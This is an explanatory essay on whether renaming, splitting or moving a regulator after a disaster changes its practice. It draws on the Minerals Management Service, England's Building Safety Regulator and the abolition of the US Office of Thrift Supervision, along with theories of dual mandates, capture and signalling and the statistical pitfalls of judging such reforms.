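# Does renaming or restructuring a regulator after a failure change how it regulates?

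## What changes when a regulator is reorganised, and how to tell

A regulator is a public body that enforces the rules for an industry. It inspects sites, grants or refuses permission, punishes breaches and publishes some of what it finds. After a disaster, governments often change the regulator as well as the rules. They may rename it, split it, merge it into another body or replace it with a new one. In *Structured to Fail*, Carrigan (2012) noted that policymakers overhauled the regulators after the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear meltdown, each time to sharpen the regulator's focus. Reorganisation here means any formal change to a regulator's name, boundaries, parent body or internal structure. The question is whether it changes how the regulator treats the industry, or only shows the public that the government has acted.

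A new name or organisation chart alone rarely seems to change much. Practice is more likely to change when the work passes to people with different habits, or when new powers, money and leaders arrive at the same time, though it is then hard to tell which of them caused the change. Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed the research in *Structuring Regulators* and concluded that structure matters but does not alone determine how well a regulator performs, because management matters too. In the US government's own performance ratings, agencies that combine regulation with other jobs scored on average 32% below other regulators, according to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book. Usually nobody can tell whether a reorganisation reduces accidents, mostly for statistical reasons.

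### The forms a reorganisation can take

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) and England's Building Safety Regulator provide an example of every form. The MMS oversaw American offshore oil until the Gulf spill of 2010, and Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* traces its history. Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

- A renaming gives the same staff, with the same powers and budget, a new name. The MMS's tax collectors came close to this in 2010, when they moved almost intact into a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue.
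- A split divides one regulator into two or more. The rest of the MMS became one bureau that leases the seabed to oil companies and another that polices safety.
- A merger does the reverse. The MMS began as one in 1982, when the Interior Secretary pulled together offshore work from two older agencies.
- A transfer moves powers to a body that already exists. In the same 1982 shake-up, the Bureau of Land Management took over duties for onshore oil and gas from another agency.
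- A new independent body takes over work that used to sit inside a larger organisation. The Building Safety Regulator left the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, on 27 January 2026.
- An internal restructuring rearranges the work and leaves the outer boundary alone. The Building Safety Regulator did this when it set up an Innovation Unit, with its own inspectors and engineers, to handle applications for new high-rise buildings.

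The forms overlap in practice, and governments often use several at once.

### What else arrives on the same day

A reorganisation almost always coincides with other changes. In the months around the break-up of the MMS, the Interior Department suspended deep-water drilling and issued two new safety rules. Congress approved $29 million in emergency money, and the administration asked for $91 million more. Carrigan counted thirteen congressional hearings in 2010 that dealt with regulation and included testimony from the agency's staff, compared with one in the previous fourteen years. The number of articles about offshore oil and gas in two leading newspapers rose from 20 in March to over 200 in May, then fell most of the way back by August. If inspectors were stricter that autumn, any of these could explain it.

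The British move also coincided with other changes, some pushing towards more scrutiny and some towards less. Alongside it, the government announced stronger leadership, the Innovation Unit and long-term investment, according to a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025). On the day of the move, the government opened a consultation on lighter treatment of telecoms work in high-rise buildings, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Building Safety* (2026).

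A new leader can change how a regulator regulates without any reorganisation. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which sues employers for discrimination. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a general counsel sympathetic to business, and the commission's litigation dropped almost at once. It rose just as abruptly when the general counsel left. If the commission had also been renamed in 1981, the new name would have seemed to cause the drop.

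### Paper, practice and accidents

A study of a reorganisation can measure the regulator's structure on paper, its oversight practice, or accidents. The structure on paper consists of statutes, names, reporting lines and budgets. Oversight practice is what the regulator observably does: its inspections, findings, refusals, penalties, orders and published reports. The public cares about accidents, but they depend on much besides the regulator.

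A regulator's formal structure is a poor guide to how it works in practice. After the offshore regulator was split, the two new bureaus still shared the New Orleans office and computer system used before the split. The same is true of central banks. A law can protect a bank's governor from dismissal, but as Carrigan and Poole explain, formal independence need not mean real independence. Economists therefore also look at how far the bank finances the government's debt, because this measures its conduct, which can contradict the statute.

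Whether a change in a regulator's practice reduces accidents is a separate question, as the evidence on British speed cameras illustrates. In his review of that evidence for the RAC Foundation, Allsop was willing to credit the cameras with the changes in speed at camera sites, where average speeds fell by 5.3 miles an hour if the camera was permanent. But he thought it took statistical analysis and judgement to decide how much of the fall in collisions the cameras had caused. A regulator's practice is roughly comparable to speed in this example, because it is closely linked to what changed and produces plenty of data. Those data can show whether the regulator regulates differently, but they can't prove that anyone is safer.

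### Four indicators of practice, and how they mislead

Inspections per site is the most obvious indicator. It measures how often inspectors visit, but not how long they stay or what they look at. It also changes when the number of sites changes. Suppose a regulator carries out 100 inspections of 50 platforms, or two per platform. If ten platforms close, the same 100 inspections work out to two and a half per platform. A regulator in the public eye also has an incentive to raise the count with quick visits to easy sites. Carrigan and Poole call this kind of drift goal displacement, in which an agency with competing goals concentrates on the ones that are easy to reach or measure and neglects its real purpose.

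The share of findings that end in a penalty is meant to measure how severe a regulator is, but it means little without the number of findings and the number of penalties. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that inspectors record 200 faults in a year and fine the companies for 20 of them, or 10%. The next year they stop recording trivial faults, record 100 and again fine 20. The share doubles to 20%, although the companies are fined no more than before. If inspectors instead get better at spotting faults, findings rise and the share falls, which makes the regulator look more lenient even though it is catching more.

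Refused applications can be a less reliable measure than they appear, as the Building Safety Regulator's figures show. Building a high-rise block of flats in England requires the regulator's approval before work starts, a stage known as gateway 2. The regulator's *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026) covers the twelve weeks just before it became independent. In that time, the regulator closed 698 applications of all kinds. It approved 32%, rejected 15% and turned away 39% as invalid, usually because essential documents were missing; applicants withdrew another 13%. Two months after the regulator became independent, its *Building control approval application data* (2026) gave an approval rate of 67% on 284 decisions.

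The approval rate hardly changed on independence, though comparing those two figures suggests that it doubled. The January rate was already about two-thirds without the invalid and withdrawn cases, and the March rate, based on far fewer decisions, appears to leave them out too. The Building Safety Regulator separated such cases from its decisions in its figures for April to June. Adding up its three main categories for those months gives an approval rate of roughly 77% without the invalid and withdrawn cases and roughly 40% with them, so the rate had risen by then, by eight to ten percentage points on either basis.

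Approval rates kept rising, and in the twelve weeks to 1 November 2026 the Building Safety Regulator approved 92% of the 403 applications it decided. The regulator could have become laxer, but applications could also have improved, or staff could be helping applicants until they pass. That help may explain why the regulator was already approving 87% of its oldest new-build cases in January, after putting a lot of staff time into them. People can also disagree about whether a high rejection rate is good or bad. In Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, an MP cites a rejection rate of around 70% as a sign that the system works badly, since the ordinary planning system turns down only 10% to 15%. Someone worried about fire safety might take the same number as a sign of rigour. The MP's figure is close to the share of applications that failed to win approval for any reason, and far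 above the 15% that the regulator itself counted as rejected.

Published reports are the last indicator, and the easiest to inflate. The Building Safety Regulator published regular figures on approvals and waiting times throughout 2026, but in November it was still promising data on investigations and enforcement for future releases. It would score well on a count of publications, so a better test is whether a regulator publishes information that could embarrass it or the companies it oversees.

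### Why accidents usually fall after a reorganisation

The first mistake to avoid is crediting a new regulator with regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone does. In a hypothetical industry that averages 4 serious accidents a year, the government replaces the regulator after a year with 9. If the underlying danger hasn't changed, the best forecast for the next year is still 4, a 56% fall that the new regulator did nothing to cause.

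If accidents happen independently of one another, an industry like this has 9 or more in about 2% of years, purely by chance. After such a year, the chance that the next one is better is about 98%. Governments reorganise regulators after bad years, so a before-and-after comparison tends to make the reorganisation look effective even if it changed nothing.

Data on speed cameras show how large this distortion can be. Highway authorities placed cameras partly where there had been many recent collisions. Allsop reports that fatal or serious collisions at a sample of 164 urban sites with mobile cameras fell by 51.6% when analysts allowed for the general trend, but by only 17.6% when they also allowed for regression to the mean. He thought the second correction was probably too large, because it compared camera sites with ordinary stretches of road, and engineers had not chosen ordinary stretches.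 But he also had older figures from a few areas, where the national trend implied about 681 serious collisions or casualties at the camera sites during the three-year baseline. There were actually 910, so perhaps a quarter of the baseline was bad luck.

To correct for regression to the mean, statisticians estimate what is normal for a site by blending its own record with the average for similar sites. Similar sites are hard to find. Allsop quotes an analyst's complaint: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" Analysts can at least look for comparisons among thousands of roads, but a country has only one offshore oil regulator, and the best available substitute is often a long run of years before the disaster.

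### Why a quiet decade proves little

The worst accidents are so rare that a long period without one is weak evidence that a reorganisation worked. Suppose an industry has a 1-in-20 chance of a disaster each year (an invented figure). Even if the reorganisation achieved nothing, the chance of sixteen years in a row without a disaster would be 0.95 to the power 16, or 44%.

Suppose the reorganisation halved the annual risk to 1 in 40. Sixteen quiet years would then have a 67% chance. Someone who began by thinking "no effect" and "halved the risk" were equally likely should, after those sixteen years, be only about 60% confident that it worked. Under the old risk, a safe run would have to last 59 years before its probability fell below 5%, the usual threshold for calling it unlikely.

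The same arithmetic makes regulators look better than they are before a disaster. By Carrigan's figures, oil operations in American federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels from 1975 to 2009. Less than three weeks before the Gulf spill, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills", which was a fair summary of the record. The spill then released an estimated 4.9 million barrels, about forty times the total for those 35 years.

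### Comparing the change with somebody else's change

The usual way to improve on a simple before-and-after comparison is difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in a group affected by the reorganisation and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that was not affected. Suppose a reorganised regulator issued 100 penalties in the year before and 130 in the year after, while a comparable regulator that was not reorganised went from 100 to 120. Subtracting the second regulator's increase of 20 from the first's increase of 30 gives an estimated effect of 10 penalties.

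The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, such as one industry always being more dangerous than the other, but not differences that change over time. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* explains that the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have moved alike without the intervention. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without it, so they check whether the two groups moved together in the years before.

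That assumption is less likely to hold after a disaster. The comparison regulator's staff also hear about the disaster and may get stricter too, which would hide a real effect. Regression to the mean can also distort the comparison, because only one of the two industries has just had its worst year. Choosing a comparison industry that had an equally bad year may not solve this, because, as *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns, matching on past results can create its own bias. If the reorganised regulator's industry has 9 accidents every year and the comparison industry normally has 4 but happened to have 9, the comparison industry will drop back to 4 by itself, and the reorganisation will look like a failure.

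Even a clean comparison of two groups measures the combined effect of everything that changed for only one of them, which may include the regulator's new name, director and funding. To isolate the effect of changing regulators, a researcher needs to compare companies that moved to a different regulator while their rules stayed the same with similar companies that did not move.

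## Why structure should matter, and why it might not

Researchers disagree about whether restructuring a regulator changes how it regulates. Economists who study incentives expect a regulator to behave differently once it has fewer conflicting jobs. Many sociologists and political scientists expect the organisation chart to change while the inspectors carry on much as before. Both views can explain why governments keep reorganising regulators after disasters, so the fact that they do is not evidence for either. The two views lead to different predictions about inspections, penalties and published findings, especially a few years after the reorganisation, when the public has lost interest.

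### Two jobs in one agency

A regulator with a dual mandate has to promote an industry, or earn revenue from it, and also police its safety. US law, for example, tells the Federal Aviation Administration to encourage both the development of civil aviation and its safety. Biber (2009) argued in *Too Many Things to Do* that such an agency will tend to neglect one of its jobs even if nobody has corrupted it and its staff want exactly what Congress wants.

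His argument depends on what outsiders can measure. Congress delegates work because it lacks the time to do it, and for the same reason it can't watch closely how officials do it. It can count the timber that leaves a forest or the oil that comes out of a well, but it can't count the accidents that inspectors prevented. Officials who want a bigger budget or an easier hearing therefore have a reason to put their effort into the job that can be counted. If the two jobs also conflict, the one that is hard to measure suffers.

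Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which must both produce timber and protect the land. For decades it kept commercial loggers out of certain areas, but there was evidence that it opened more of these areas as timber became more valuable. In 1964 Congress took away its power to create or abolish wilderness areas. The preference for timber was entrenched among the staff. According to Carrigan and Poole, the service hired people who shared it, used training to weed out nonconformists, and moved rangers around so that they didn't get too close to local communities. Employees like these would take their habits into any successor agency.

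Biber acknowledges that Congress may have wanted this outcome, which would weaken his case. Congress passed laws that described many uses for the forests, but its budget requests were for more timber. If timber was its real priority, the Forest Service was following instructions, and splitting the agency would have achieved little unless Congress also changed its mind.

A dual mandate can also do harm by confusing staff. Laboratory and field experiments have found that people work harder towards specific, demanding goals, while staff with several conflicting goals spend time working out which one matters. Carrigan and Poole cite the former US Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had to find and remove illegal immigrants and also help farms bring in foreign workers. Research linked these conflicts to low morale. On this view, a split should give staff a clearer sense of purpose, which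 fits Carrigan's statistical finding that regulators perform worse on average when they also have jobs other than regulation.

### What a split does to effort

Biber's argument draws largely on the economics in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why firms so often pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores, so the teachers concentrate on what the test covers and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. An employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the reward for whatever competes with it, but only the second is possible if nobody can measure the task.

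A simplified version of their model shows what a split can do. Suppose an agency puts effort e_p into production and e_s into safety. Politicians reward each unit of effort at rates b_p and b_s, for example with larger budgets or friendlier hearings. The agency chooses the two efforts to maximise:

b_p e_p + b_s e_s − (e_p² + e_s²)/2 − c e_p e_s

The first two terms are the rewards. The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The last term represents the conflict between the two jobs. If c is positive, work on one makes the other harder, perhaps because the same managers have to do both.

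The agency adds safety effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when b_s = e_s + c e_p. The matching condition for production is b_p = e_p + c e_s. Solving the two equations together gives:

e_s = (b_s − c b_p) / (1 − c²)

With the invented values b_p = 1, b_s = 0.6 and c = 0.5, safety effort is 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13, and production effort is about 0.93. The agency puts only a seventh as much effort into safety as into production, even though politicians reward safety at 60% of the rate for production.

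Splitting the agency in two, with separate staff, removes the last term. The safety agency then puts in 0.6, more than four times as much as before, even though the reward for safety is no higher. If the disaster fades from memory and the reward drops to 0.1, safety effort also drops to 0.1, which is less than the combined agency managed before the split. The split still helps, because a combined agency would put no effort into safety at that reward. It stops production from crowding out safety, but it doesn't create a reward for safety.

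Politicians could get the same result without a split by raising the combined agency's reward for safety from 0.6 to 0.95, which would also bring its safety effort to 0.6. But they would have to measure safety work well enough to reward it. They could instead halve the reward for production, which would raise safety effort to 0.47 but cut production effort to 0.27. A split is attractive when politicians want both jobs done and can measure only one.

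How much a split helps depends on c, and a formal dual mandate doesn't show that c is large. Before the Gulf spill, the MMS's tax collectors and offshore staff worked under different associate directors, and only a few senior officials dealt with both groups. Carrigan and Poole report that reformers had been trying to get the two groups to work together more. If c was already close to zero, separating them removed very little crowding-out. The conflict between leasing the seabed and regulating drilling may have been more serious, since the offshore staff handled both.

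The model also assumes that the two new agencies don't compete for anything. If they draw on the same budget, the conflict moves up to the minister or legislature that divides the money.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also looked at how an employer should divide tasks between two workers. They found that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, along with stronger rewards, and the other should get the rest. The result depends on extra assumptions, and they called it only suggestive. It supports a separate safety agency, but it also implies that the agency's staff, whose work is harder to measure, will have weak outside incentives. Much would then depend on whether the agency employs people who will work hard without them.

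### What a split can lose

Two goals can conflict even when work towards one helps with the other. Carrigan thinks research on agencies has often missed this because it treats goals and tasks as the same thing. In the model, c is negative when tasks help each other. With the same rewards and c = −0.2, a combined agency puts 0.83 into safety. Splitting the agency cuts this to 0.6, because the safety staff lose the help from the other side.

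In 2010 Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, and Paul Volcker, a former chair, stressed its expertise. Defenders of the arrangement also argued that contact with banks gave the Fed useful data for setting monetary policy and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that the Fed might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Both arguments are plausible, and both concern the same contact with banks. Congress left supervision with the Fed but created a vice chairman to take charge of it, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

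The government had created the MMS partly to end divided oversight. Critics blamed poor coordination between the two older agencies for losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas taxes. Carrigan warns of a cycle in which governments create regulators with several purposes, disband them and later create them again. In this cycle, each reorganisation addresses the most recent complaint but brings back an older problem.

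Some jobs are almost impossible to separate. Biber points out that it would be silly to have different agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land. They would need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would face all the conflicts the split was supposed to remove.

A government can also keep the jobs in one agency and give another agency the power to object. Under the US Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before doing anything that might harm a protected species, and private citizens can enforce the requirement in court. Biber thinks this kind of check can be more effective than advice alone, but also leads to more litigation.

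### Capture by the industry

The theory of regulatory capture puts the problem outside the agency. A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees at the expense of the public. Barkow, in *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), gives four main reasons why this happens:

- Companies have more money and better organisation than public interest groups, so they can watch a regulator closely and challenge its decisions.
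- They lobby and contribute to campaigns, which gives them influence over the politicians who oversee the regulator. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats from Congress to cut its budget if it regulated aggressively.
- Senior officials may hope to work in the industry later and don't want to make enemies there.
- The regulator needs information that often only the companies have.

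A new name affects none of these, and a split doesn't directly affect them either. A split could also make matters worse. Carrigan argues that a regulator with several jobs attracts attention from the public and from a wider range of politicians, and that both can counterbalance the industry. A narrower agency may lose that attention.

Independence is a more direct response because it can protect a regulator from political pressure, but its effect depends on where the pressure comes from. Barkow notes that freeing an agency from the president does little good if companies can work through Congress or other agencies instead. Funding a regulator with industry fees protects it from threats to its budget, though critics worry that this will make it depend on the companies.

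That worry can be mistaken. The MMS's fees gave it a reason to be strict with oil companies, although critics said they had made it too friendly. Carrigan and Poole explain that the fees came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so the agency stood to collect more if it refused permission to produce.

Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, pointed out that her proposals leave open what to do about an agency that is already captured. Congress could redesign the agency, but Bagley thought the public might wait a very long time for that. He thought politicians need good information about where capture exists and how it works, and the political will to remove it. A disaster can create that will for a while, but it doesn't show whether capture caused the failure.

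### Reorganisation as ceremony and politics

Scholars in a different tradition doubt that formal structure has much to do with daily work. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt a structure because society regards it as proper, which brings them legitimacy and resources whether or not the structure helps them do their job. To keep working, they separate the official structure from what staff do and avoid looking too closely at the gap. A regulator that creates a safety directorate and writes a new mission statement might therefore inspect exactly as it did before.

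In *Organizing Political Life*, March and Olsen (1983) reviewed a long series of attempts to reorganise the US federal government and found little sign that they had delivered the promised efficiency. They thought that announcing a reorganisation had a value of its own, because it showed that leaders were in charge and that government could improve. If they are right, a politician gets most of the benefit when the reorganisation is announced and has little reason to check the results.

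Christopher Hood suggested a more calculating motive in *The Blame Game* (2011), which describes how politicians can hand a risky job to a separate body so that it takes the blame when something goes wrong. They can also reorganise so often that the organisation responsible for a failure no longer exists by the time the failure comes to light. One sign of this motive would be a new body that is responsible for safety but lacks the money or powers to do much about it.

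The US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001, fits parts of this account. President Bush at first opposed the department. According to research that Carrigan and Poole summarise, he changed his mind partly to avoid losing an important political fight, although his administration believed the department might make it harder to respond to terrorism. The agencies that moved into it took on new security duties without larger budgets, which left them less to spend on their existing programmes. So a reorganisation with largely political motives can still change what agencies do, though not necessarily in the way politicians advertised.

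### How a symbol can have real effects

Symbols can also change an agency for the better. An engineer who would never work for a disgraced regulator might apply to its successor, and if the new body has "safety" in its name, journalists and victims' families can use the name to hold it to account. March and Olsen themselves conceded that repeating the same ideas over many years could change what people expected of government.

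Daniel Carpenter's work on reputation explains why an agency might respond to such expectations. He argues that agencies guard their standing with the people who can help or hurt them, including politicians, scientists and the press, because a good reputation brings them power. Carrigan and Poole retell his example of Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture. Wiley gathered evidence that additives in food and medicine were harmful and built a movement around it, which helped bring about the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. His bureau gained broad new powers because people had come to see it as the expert.

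Reputation can also distort an agency's priorities, because it depends on the work that outsiders notice. The bureau's successor, the Food and Drug Administration, built its reputation on careful approval of new drugs but, as Carrigan and Poole note, paid less attention to drugs already on the market. If reputation drives a reorganised regulator, its visible work should improve more than its hidden work. It might issue more fines while doing no more to check whether companies have fixed the faults.

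Two regulators can also respond to the same pressure differently, depending on how their staff see their role. Sharon Gilad, whose study Carrigan and Poole describe, compared Britain's Financial Services Authority with the banking supervisors at the Bank of Israel. Both had to keep banks sound and protect customers, and both faced pressure from politicians and the media to do more for customers. The Israeli supervisors saw the soundness of banks as their real job and resisted the pressure. The British authority wanted above all to be a world leader in regulation. It put substantial resources into a new approach to customers and neglected the risks banks were taking, which left Britain more exposed than Israel to the financial crisis.

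This suggests that a new regulator with no settled identity may follow public opinion more readily than an old one. That would help after a disaster, when the public wants safety, but it could hurt later if the public wants something else.

### When a change tells outsiders anything

People outside a regulator usually can't see whether it has really reformed, so they have to judge by what it does in public. Michael Spence studied a similar problem in hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He showed that employers can use a degree to identify able people, even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. Similarly, a regulator's public act is evidence of reform only if the act would be worthwhile for a reformed regulator but not for an unreformed one.

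Suppose (again with invented numbers) that winning back public trust is worth 10 to a regulator, and that a new name costs 1, mostly for signs and stationery, whether or not anything else has changed. Both a reformed regulator and an unreformed one would gain from the new name, so both would take it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of real reform before the renaming should still think so afterwards. The same applies to a company that renames itself after a scandal.

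Now suppose the regulator can accept a binding duty to publish every inspection report, including those that reveal its own mistakes. The burden might be 4 for a reformed regulator, mainly in staff time, but 15 for an unreformed one, because the reports would expose the visits that its inspectors skipped. Only the reformed regulator would accept, so the public could infer from acceptance that the regulator had reformed.

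The duty has to be binding. If an unreformed regulator could hold back embarrassing reports, its burden might fall from 15 to 3, and it would accept the duty too. Even a binding duty might not deter it just after a disaster, when its survival is at stake. Trust might then be worth 20, which would outweigh the burden of 15. A promise of openness is therefore less informative when regulators are most likely to make one.

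A duty to publish can also deter a regulator that has reformed. Stricter inspectors find more faults, so a reformed regulator may look worse at first than a lax one. If the expected embarrassment raised its cost of accepting the duty from 4 to 12, it would refuse just as the lax one does, and the public could not tell from a refusal whether a regulator had reformed.

A legislature often imposes the duty, so compliance is weak evidence of the regulator's own intentions, though the contents of the reports can still be informative. American environmental law works partly in this way. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to publish a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Biber reports that by 2002 they were producing about 500 of these a year, along with roughly 50,000 shorter assessments. He believes the requirement greatly changed how agencies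 make decisions and describes how it could push them to look for less harmful options, but the number of documents doesn't show how often they chose one.

### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories could be true of the same regulator. All but the reputation theory predict that a new name alone should change little. Under the reputation theory, a name could have some effect through recruitment and public expectations. The table shows what each theory predicts for larger changes and what evidence would count against it.

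| Theory | What should happen after a split or a move to a new body | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Safety work rises, mostly where the two jobs had competed for the same staff, and falls again if politicians lose interest | Safety work rises just as much at similar regulators that stayed whole |
| Shared information | Coordination gets worse where one job had helped the other | Staff make quicker and better-informed decisions after losing access to the other side |
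| Capture | Enforcement gets tougher only if the regulator's funding, information or career paths also change | Enforcement gets tougher and stays tougher while all of these remain the same |
| Ceremony | Charts and mission statements change, but inspections and penalties don't | Inspections change for years without new staff, money or powers |
| Symbolic politics | Leaders announce the change soon after a scandal and rarely check the results | Leaders set measurable targets and act when the regulator misses them |
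| Blame avoidance | The new body gets responsibility without matching powers or money | Ministers give it strong powers and still answer for its failures |
| Reputation | Visible work improves more than hidden work | Both improve equally |
| Signalling | Outsiders learn something only from acts that an unreformed regulator would find too costly | Cheap changes reliably predict which regulators have reformed |

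## Banks moved to a new supervisor

The best comparison of companies that changed regulator with companies that didn't comes from American banking, so it concerns loans and balance sheets, not industrial safety. In July 2011 the US government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which critics had accused of leniency before the financial crisis, and gave its powers to existing supervisors. Granja and Leuz (2017) found in *The Death of a Regulator* that former OTS banks faced stricter supervision after the change. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

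This is good evidence that moving banks to another supervisor can change how they are supervised. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of reorganisation, because the supervisor these banks moved to already had its own staff, manuals and habits.

### How the comparison works

Thrifts are savings banks that specialise in home loans. The OTS supervised about 10% of American deposit-taking institutions, which held 8.5% of deposits. Two of the largest thrifts it supervised, Washington Mutual and IndyMac, failed during the crisis. Government inspectors found that the OTS had directed IndyMac and another thrift to backdate payments from their parent companies, which made the thrifts look better capitalised than they were.

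In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered the OTS closed. On 21 July 2011, 649 thrifts passed to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which has supervised national banks since 1863. Another 59 passed to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which dates from 1933. Congress moved all the thrifts, healthy or not, so they couldn't choose whether to move. This matters because banks sometimes pick a supervisor they expect to be easy on them. Countrywide, a big mortgage lender, changed its charter in 2006 to come under the OTS. Only 39 of the 649 thrifts left the OCC for another supervisor in the first year.

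Granja and Leuz used commercial banks that kept their old supervisor as the comparison group, with data from 2005 to 2015. To measure strictness, they applied difference-in-differences to banks across the country. To measure lending, they compared banks within the same county, using roughly this equation:

ln(loans) = β × (former OTS bank, from 2011 on) + bank-in-county effect + county-in-year effect + controls

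The bank-in-county effect removes lasting differences between banks, the county-in-year effect removes local booms and slumps, and β measures the difference that remains. In an invented example, a thrift's lending in a county grows from $10 million to $12 million, while a commercial bank's grows from $20 million to $22 million. The thrift's lending has grown by 20% and the commercial bank's by 10%, so the thrift's has risen by about 9% relative to the commercial bank's (1.20/1.10 ≈ 1.09).

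The main worry about comparing thrifts with commercial banks is that they were never much alike. Home loans made up about 41% of thrifts' assets, compared with 17% at commercial banks, and the crisis had started in the housing market. Granja and Leuz found no significant difference in lending trends between the two groups in any year before 2011. When they compared thrifts only with commercial banks of similar size and with a similar share of business loans, the estimated effect on lending was larger. They also found that thrifts recognized more bad loans both where house prices had fallen a lot and where they had hardly fallen.

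### What the new supervisors did differently

The table gives the main estimates, except those for lending. Each is the change at former OTS banks beyond the change at commercial banks. The last three rows cover only publicly listed banks.

| Measure | Estimated change | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Non-performing loans, as a share of assets | up 0.38 percentage points | about 1.3% at thrifts |
| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of assets | up 0.018 points | about 0.1% |
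| Loans written off, as a share of assets | up 0.026 points | about 0.1% |
| Chance of a formal enforcement action in any quarter | up 1 point | 0.7% across all banks |
| Yearly turnover of board members | up 2.3 points | about 6% |
| Chance that an executive director leaves in a year | up 5.4 points | about 6% at thrifts |
| Share of banks that report using risk models | up 9.7 points | about 43% at thrifts |

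The estimate for risk models is the least certain. If nothing had really changed, chance alone would produce a difference that large between 5% and 10% of the time.

The ratio of non-performing loans, on which borrowers have fallen far behind, jumped straight after the handover. New loans had hardly had time to go wrong by then, so worse lending by thrifts probably didn't cause the rise. Banks also pointed to the change of supervisor. BankFinancial told investors that the OCC's practices differed from those of the OTS and would make some loans harder to renew. SFS Financial moved $67 million of loans into worse categories to meet the new standards.

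If the jump happened because the old supervisor, the OTS, was lenient, it should be biggest where the OTS was most lenient. Newspapers had criticised the director of the OTS's western region for being too close to the banks. Non-performing loans rose more in that region, by 0.5 points compared with 0.3 elsewhere, but enforcement actions rose slightly less than elsewhere.

The new supervisors' enforcement orders were also roughly 60% longer and demanded more of banks. Granja and Leuz read about 500 orders issued against thrifts before and after the transfer. The new supervisors were about 40 percentage points more likely than the OTS to demand changes in how a bank graded the risk of its loans, and 33 points more likely to demand better information about borrowers. Both gaps remained in comparisons of orders against the same bank, although the first shrank to 28 points. This part of the study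 has no comparison group, so some of the difference could come from supervisors in general getting tougher after the crisis.

Most of the change seems to have come from the OCC. The chance of an enforcement action in any quarter rose by about 1.1 percentage points at thrifts that went to the OCC and by only 0.2 points at those that went to the FDIC. The FDIC's thrifts set aside more money for losses, but their non-performing loans did not clearly increase. So even transfers to established supervisors can have very different effects, depending on the supervisor.

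On the day of the transfer, 674 OTS employees joined the OCC. The OCC trained them in its own policies and systems, and the two agencies had already carried out some joint examinations. So inherited staff don't always continue the old regulator's practices. They may have adapted because they joined a larger organisation with established routines, but Granja and Leuz didn't compare thrifts by who examined them, so this is a guess.

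### How the banks responded

Former OTS banks increased their small-business lending by about 9% relative to commercial banks in the same counties, which Granja and Leuz round to 10%. The true effect could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%. Stricter supervision could easily have reduced lending instead, because a bank that admits losses has less capital to support new loans.

Granja and Leuz divided the thrifts at the median of a standard capital ratio and found that lending rose by about 30% in the better-capitalised half and fell by about 20% in the other half. Average lending might have fallen if the move had come during a banking crisis, when more banks are short of capital.

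Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors pushed thrifts to improve their management, which made them better at judging small businesses. Lending did rise more at thrifts with high board turnover. At thrifts where an executive director left, it nearly tripled relative to commercial banks, an increase so large that other changes at those thrifts probably contributed. The improvements also raised running costs from about 3.7% of assets to more than 4.1%, and profitability hardly changed, which may explain why thrifts hadn't made the improvements on their own.

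The habits of the local OCC office also seem to have mattered. Lending rose by about 21% where the office was used to banks with far more business loans than the local thrifts. It didn't rise where the office's existing banks looked more like thrifts, though this was partly because more of the thrifts there were short of capital. A transfer can therefore bring in the new supervisor's preferences as well as its standards, and an examiner used to business lending may steer a savings bank towards it whether or not that makes the bank safer.

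Others can check much of this work. Granja (2024) published the code and public data behind *The Death of a Regulator*, but couldn't share some commercial data, including data on company boards.

### The same bank under two supervisors

The thrifts changed supervisor only once, so anything else that affected them in July 2011 could be mistaken for the effect of the transfer. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues largely avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2014) by studying banks that change supervisor repeatedly.

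American banks with a state charter answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one. After a 1994 law, the two began to take turns examining healthy banks, every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, loans, management and three other factors. Because the turns follow a calendar, a bank that gets into trouble is about as likely to face one supervisor as the other. If both applied the same standards, they should lower ratings about equally often.

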